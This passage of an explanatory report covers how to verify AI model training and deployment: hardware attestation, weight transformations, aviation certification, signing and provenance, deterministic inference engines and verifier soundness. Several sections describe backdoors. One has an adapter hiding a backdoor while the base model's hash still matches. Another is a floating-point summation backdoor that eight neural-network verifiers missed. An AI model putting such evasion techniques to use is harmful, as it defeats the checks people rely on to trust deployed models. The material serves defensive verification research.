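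When the server starts, each layer of software hashes the next one and adds the hash to the chip's registers before handing over control. The final value therefore depends on the whole sequence of firmware, operating system and programs. The training software adds the hashes of its settings and data in the same way, and at the end it adds the hash of the weights. The chip then signs the registers with a key that is never supposed to leave it. A verifier checks the signature and compares the values with those the approved software should produce.

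*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a working version, AICert. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, built it with the security company Mithril Security. AICert turns the instructions for a fine-tuning job into a signed document that ties the final weights to the code, the data and the amount of computation. Someone who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the document.

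AICert is an early prototype that covers only fine-tuning, requires publicly available data and runs only on Microsoft's Azure cloud. No outsider had audited it when Aguirre and Millet announced it. They write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also say that the project doesn't yet detect poisoned data or models. The second statement is more reliable, because a signature on the hash of a poisoned dataset is still valid.

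### One run that nobody could repeat

An attestation doesn't require the run to be repeatable. Suppose a developer runs a recipe 50 times with atomic additions switched on and gets 50 different files. For each file, the hardware can sign a true statement that this code ran on these data and produced a file with this hash, even if nobody knows the order of the additions.

Attestation suits theorems that hold for every execution, because the user only needs to know that running A on D produced w. The developer can keep the fastest kernels and change the layout after a failure if the theorem allows for both and the attestation covers the software on every machine that took part.

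Relying on a theorem about most seeds also requires that the developer can't choose the seed. The attested program could draw the seed inside the protected hardware, along with the noise for differential privacy. But the developer could still run the job 50 times and publish only one of the signed statements. To count the attempts, a verifier needs a public log or a hardware counter that every run has to advance.

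Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is correct. If a kernel has a race condition or a GPU silently returns a wrong number, the signature is still valid, but a theorem about every order of addition may no longer cover the file.

### The trust that hardware requires

A TPM mainly records what software the machine loaded. It doesn't stop someone who controls the machine from interfering with the GPU's memory later. *Confidential GPUs* are meant to address this by isolating their memory from the rest of the machine and signing statements about their own state. Aguirre and Millet name Azure's confidential GPUs as the next step for their project. Large runs also have to protect the traffic between GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that NVIDIA's current technology lacks both the interface and the speed to hash that traffic continuously.

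A user who relies on an attestation has to trust the chipmaker to build the chip correctly and protect the signing keys. In a cloud, the user usually has to trust the provider too, because AICert and similar systems use a virtual TPM, which the provider's software supplies. Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted hardware through design flaws and physical access, and anyone who extracts a signing key can sign false statements about any run.

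A company and its customers may accept this trust, but rival governments are less likely to, because only a few firms make the chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach data centres, and that chips with an open design would take even longer because countries would have to agree on the design.

Trusted hardware can also repeat selected parts of a run instead of hosting all of it, as in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. Xia and colleagues report that this system adds 11–36% to training time. For a model with 14 billion weights, the developer has to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples, or roughly 90 to 150 terabytes per million examples.

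## Carrying the guarantee from the file to the running system

An audit or a proof of training can tie a theorem to one trained model file, but users rarely run that exact file. Someone fine-tunes it, stores its weights in fewer bits, converts it to another format and loads it into an *engine*, the program that answers requests. Any of these steps can produce something the theorem doesn't cover.

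| Change | Hash | Behaviour | What someone must show again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | New | Changes on purpose | Nearly everything, for both stages of training together |
| Adding an adapter | Original file keeps its hash | Changes on purpose | The property for the file and adapter together |
| Merging models | New | Can change completely | Everything |
| Quantization | New | Usually changes a little | That the property's margin absorbs the change |
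| Lossless format conversion | New | Same if the same operations run | That the values and operations match |
| Compilation | Weights keep theirs, the program gets a new one | Rounding can change, and a bug can change more | That the program computes the described function |
| Serving engine | Weights keep theirs | Can vary with load and settings | The property for every way the engine may run |

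### When the weights change

Fine-tuning is more training, so a theorem about the original procedure A no longer describes the result. Differential privacy is an exception, because once a model satisfies it, changing the weights without using the private data again cannot weaken the guarantee. That guarantee does not cover the fine-tuning data, which need their own protection.

An adapter, such as the small added weights that LoRA trains, usually comes as a separate file. A user who checks only the original model's hash will get a match even if the adapter contains a backdoor. Merging the adapter into the model creates a new file, and rounding during the merge can change the model's behaviour again. In bfloat16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 gives 1. The merged file loses that change, but an engine that applies the adapter separately can keep it.

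Some developers also merge models by averaging their weights, but two good models can have a bad average. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. Averaging those weights gives a = b = 0, so the merged network always returns zero.

Testing the changed model on fresh examples is often enough to check its ordinary error rate. Users can also measure how often it disagrees with the original on unlabelled inputs, since its error rate can't exceed the original's by more than the disagreement rate. Neither test gives much information about rare triggers.

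### Lossless conversions and lossy ones

A file's hash can change even when the weights stay the same. Every bfloat16 number is also a 32-bit number with sixteen zeros at the end, so converting Open-1B's weights to 32 bits would double the file's size and change its hash without changing any weight. A user can check this by converting the weights back and comparing hashes. Converting 32-bit weights to bfloat16 generally rounds each one, by up to 0.4%, and nobody can recover the originals from the new file.

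Quantization is a lossy conversion to a coarser format. If the allowed values are multiples of 0.1, a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. The conversion is usually deterministic and takes little compute, so an auditor can repeat it in full and confirm which trained artifact the quantized file came from. The theorem must still be shown to hold for the rounded weights.

Even a lossless conversion can change the outputs if the engine uses different kernels for the new format. *Beyond a Better Score* (2026), a protocol for judging models that AI agents build, therefore requires assessors to judge the computation that the exported model actually performs. Under its rules, a changed file-format flag alone doesn't prove that the function changed, and source code counts as evidence only if it belongs to the exported model.

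### Budgeting for the change

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, work out how much an implementation may change a model's outputs before the model stops meeting its requirements. Let f be the true answer, f₁ the trained model and f₂ the version on the aircraft. For the average error,

average |f₂ − f| ≤ average |f₁ − f| + largest |f₂ − f₁|

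One of their models estimates a helicopter's weight. Its average error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, so the implementation could change any output by up to 0.017 without exceeding the limit. Other measures of accuracy allowed smaller changes, the strictest only 0.008.

The team then measured the largest change over 4,288 test inputs. A 32-bit version on an embedded processor passed, changing the output by at most 0.0000007. A 16-bit floating-point version (0.003) and a 14-bit integer version (0.002) also passed. Bfloat16 and 12-bit integer versions failed, both reaching 0.02. A format that fails this check may still be accurate enough, because the formula assumes that every output changes by the largest amount. Engineers could find out by testing that version against the true answers.

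The measured maximum isn't a proven limit for inputs that weren't tested. Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof to future work and suggest stating a limit on the probability that the change exceeds the budget. Both models they tested were small.

Their conversions also required manual work. The code generators didn't accept the exported files as they were, and the weight estimator used an operation that none of the generators supported, so the team rebuilt that model by hand. The team used ONNX, a common exchange format, which describes operations mathematically but sometimes omits critical details and doesn't define what happens when a number overflows. To specify the exact function, a description would also have to give the number formats, the order of every operation and how the hardware carries out each one.

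### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation guidance treats the trained model and the implemented one as separate objects. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, summarizes the approach of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Developers have to document every transformation between training and use and show that it doesn't degrade the model's behaviour. If they later change the hardware or software that runs the model, they have to work out which parts of the earlier approval still hold.

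A joint European and American standard, ED-324/ARP6983, follows the same division. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) describes the standard's main aim for implementation as *semantics preservation*, meaning that the trained model keeps its meaning on the final hardware. Bit-identical outputs are one way to show this, but Valot and colleagues consider them hard to achieve and propose their error budget as an alternative. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers cannot check semantics preservation by examining software components one at a time and have to check it in the integrated system.

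Neither document is final. EASA published its current concept paper in March 2024, proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, and proposed a successor to that paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). ED-324 was still a draft in late October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December, according to the web page of the EUROCAE group writing it (*WG-114*). The first version of the standard will cover only the two less critical of the four assurance levels that Bezzecchi and colleagues discuss.

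The US Federal Aviation Administration objects that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of evaluating the deployed model. Researchers on guaranteed safe AI face the same choice between proving things about a procedure and proving them about a file.

### Signatures and provenance records

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a method for signing models. The publisher hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. A user can check the signature to confirm that the files are the ones the key's holder signed. The folder can include the settings, the adapter and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so the signature can cover more than the weights. The signature provides no evidence about how the publisher trained the model or whether it is safe, since a publisher can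 also sign a backdoored model.

A provenance record states where a file came from. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for such records, originally for ordinary software. Its first level requires a record of the build. The second requires the hosted service that ran the build to sign the record, and the third also requires that service to stop users from forging records or interfering with other builds.

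For a quantized model, a useful record would list the hash of the original weights, the converter's version and settings, and the hash of the output. A chain of such records can connect the file in use to the trained artifact. But relying on a record requires trusting the service that signed it. A record can also accurately describe a faulty conversion, since SLSA doesn't check whether the converter preserved the property in the theorem. Nor does the record cover how an engine later runs the file.

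### The same weights with different answers

Even a perfect chain of hashes does not determine the model's answers. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe an answer as a function of the prompt, the sampling seed, the model, the deployment, a set of fixed kernel settings and the *batch state*, which includes the other requests in progress. When they changed only the load on the SGLang engine, the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed.

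Changing the chip can also change the result. Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications on three kinds of NVIDIA GPU with 32-bit arithmetic. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three GPUs with NVIDIA's library, but all seven did with the team's own kernels, which fix the order of addition. These kernels cover only the model's linear layers, and attention still uses the engine's own code.

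The prompt may also differ. Cooper and colleagues found that the template for one Llama model inserts the date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts produced different answers on different GPUs, when the answers would otherwise have matched. A record of the deployed system therefore needs to include the template, the sampling settings and the engine's configuration as well as the weights.

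### Vosti: proving that an engine repeats itself

To save time, inference engines process requests in batches. They process each prompt (*prefill*), in chunks if it is long, and then generate the answer one token at a time (*decoding*). They also cache the attention keys and values of earlier tokens, and may reuse them for another request that begins with the same text. None of these variations should affect the answer, but batch-invariant kernels address only some of them.

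Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define determinism for the engine as a whole. Fix a configuration, consisting of the weights, the number formats and everything in the hardware and software that affects values. For each request, write down the sequence of outputs, where each output consists of the chosen token and its *logits*, the scores that the model gave to every possible next token. The engine is deterministic if, for any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, in any two executions,

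outputs₁ is a beginning of outputs₂, or outputs₂ is a beginning of outputs₁

with every bit of the logits equal. The definition allows for one answer being further along than the other. It doesn't require the engine to finish an answer, or to be right. An engine that always returned zeros would satisfy it.

The deterministic modes of two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, do not meet this standard. Qin and colleagues compared logits for Gemma3-4B across four kinds of variation. The table gives the number of pairs that matched bit for bit. FA3 (FlashAttention-3) and Triton are alternative attention kernels.

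| Engine and attention kernels | Different batches | Different chunks | Prefill against decoding | Cached text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
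| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

On Llama3.1-8B, three of these four production set-ups matched on every pair, so a mode that works for one model may not work for another. Xin and colleagues class both engines' modes as batch-invariant, but they tested them with other models. One cause of the Gemma mismatches is that FA3 restricts attention to recent tokens only if the longest text in the batch requires it. Whether it does so also changes how the kernel divides its sums, so another user's long request can alter the rounding of a short one. Qin and colleagues don't regard every mismatch as a bug, since the modes may be good enough for their intended uses.

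Vosti fixes its kernels and their settings when it loads the model, based only on the model and the hardware. The proof that this works has two parts.

The first part covers the engine, which Qin and colleagues wrote in the language Rust and checked with Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct. They treat each GPU operation as an unknown function of one request's input. They then prove that every cached key and value equals what the engine would get by processing the preceding tokens again with an empty cache. If this holds before a step, it holds after it, whether the engine has shared, deleted or recomputed parts of the cache. By induction, the logits depend only on the configuration and the request's own tokens:

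logits = Forward(configuration, tokens so far)

The other part shows that each kernel is such a function. An analyzer compares two runs of the same kernel, for example one that multiplies a whole batch and one that multiplies a single row of it. It matches the operations that produce that row and checks that they have equal inputs and come in the same order. Attention needs an extra argument, because a run on a longer text may process blocks of keys that the selected token isn't allowed to use. The analyzer proves that these blocks leave every bit of the token's running totals unchanged.

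The engine has about 14,000 lines of code. Its proof has about 65,000 lines, and Verus checks it in 53 seconds. Qin and colleagues also tested seven Llama and Gemma models with 784 comparisons each, and all 5,488 matched.

Users still have to trust the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU code, the GPU, the analyzer, and the translation of the analyzer's results into assumptions that Verus can use. The attention proof also assumes that no value in the calculation is infinite or undefined, which Vosti doesn't check while running. Vosti runs on one GPU and doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models. It decodes 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but is slower than SGLang's deterministic modes.

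Vosti supports a guarantee about a served model by making test results carry over to later use. If a tester sends a prompt with a given seed and gets a safe answer, every user who sends the same prompt and seed to the same configuration gets the same answer, no matter how busy the engine is. This benefit doesn't extend to prompts the tester never tried.

### Why a proof about real numbers can fail in use

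Researchers use *verifiers* to cover untested inputs. These are programs that try to prove a property for every input in some region, such as that all images close to a given image get the same label. Many verifiers calculate lower and upper limits on each neuron's value, rounding outwards so that the exact value always lies between them.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that these limits contain the network's output in exact real-number arithmetic. The deployed network rounds, so its output can depend on the order of addition. They call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its proofs hold for the real-number network, and *practically sound* if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce.

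They exploit the difference with a neuron that adds

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴, with 512 ones

The exact total is 512, and 32-bit arithmetic from left to right also gives 512. But if the machine starts with 2²⁴, each addition of 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, and the total is 0. Szász and colleagues connected such a neuron to a backdoor that changes the network's answers when the total is 0. A verifier that adds from left to right computes 512 as both the lower and upper limit, so its analysis leaves out the case that triggers the backdoor.

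They built this and similar backdoors into a network that reads handwritten digits, and tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups. All ten set-ups missed the backdoor above, although none of the eight software and hardware environments they tried added numbers in an order that would trigger it. All ten also missed a more effective backdoor that reacts to the number format. With it, the network read 98.11% of the digits correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other. The verifiers did catch a third backdoor, which made accuracy on a GPU 0.11% for one image at a time and 98.11% for ten at a time.

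Calculating the limits with more digits wouldn't help, because the verifier would still be analyzing the wrong function. Szász and colleagues prove that using the deployed network's order of addition, precision and rounding does help. The deployment environment therefore has to be deterministic, and its details have to be available to the verifier. If the order can vary, the verifier needs the orders that give the smallest and largest totals. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't reliably find these orders, and the researchers suspect that finding them is computationally intractable in general.

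A cruder method is to allow for the worst rounding that any order could cause. For n numbers, a standard limit on the error is (n − 1) × u × the sum of their absolute values. Here this gives

513 × 2⁻²⁴ × (512 + 2²⁴ + 2²⁴) ≈ 1,026

The total could then lie anywhere between −514 and 1,538. That range includes 0, so the verifier would have to consider the backdoor. But such ranges widen from layer to layer, so the verifier may end up unable to prove anything about a network that has no backdoor. The formula also doesn't hold for tensor cores, which need their own error limit.

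Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another way to get practical soundness, because its rounding errors have known limits. An engine like Vosti would also make verification easier by keeping the order of operations fixed, but the verifier would still have to model how the chip rounds.

### Testing which model answers

Users of an online service usually can't see the weights or the engine, and the provider might save money by serving a quantized or smaller model without telling them. Two methods from 2025 let an outsider who has a copy of the promised model look for such a swap.

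With TOPLOC, the provider sends a short fingerprint of the model's largest internal values along with each answer. The checker runs the promised model over the finished text, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the values within a tolerance. DiFR can work from the tokens alone if the provider reveals the sampling seed. The checker works out which token the promised model would have picked at each position and measures how far the answer differs from those choices. Ordinary rounding causes occasional small differences, while a different model or a coarser number format causes more.

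Both methods are statistical because they have to tolerate rounding differences that occur even when the provider runs the right model. They can expose a provider who routinely serves a cheaper model, but a slightly altered model that misbehaves only on a rare trigger could pass. If the provider's engine were deterministic and the checker used the same configuration, the checker could require outputs to match bit for bit. Even then, a match would cover only the answers checked, and the provider could serve other users a different model.
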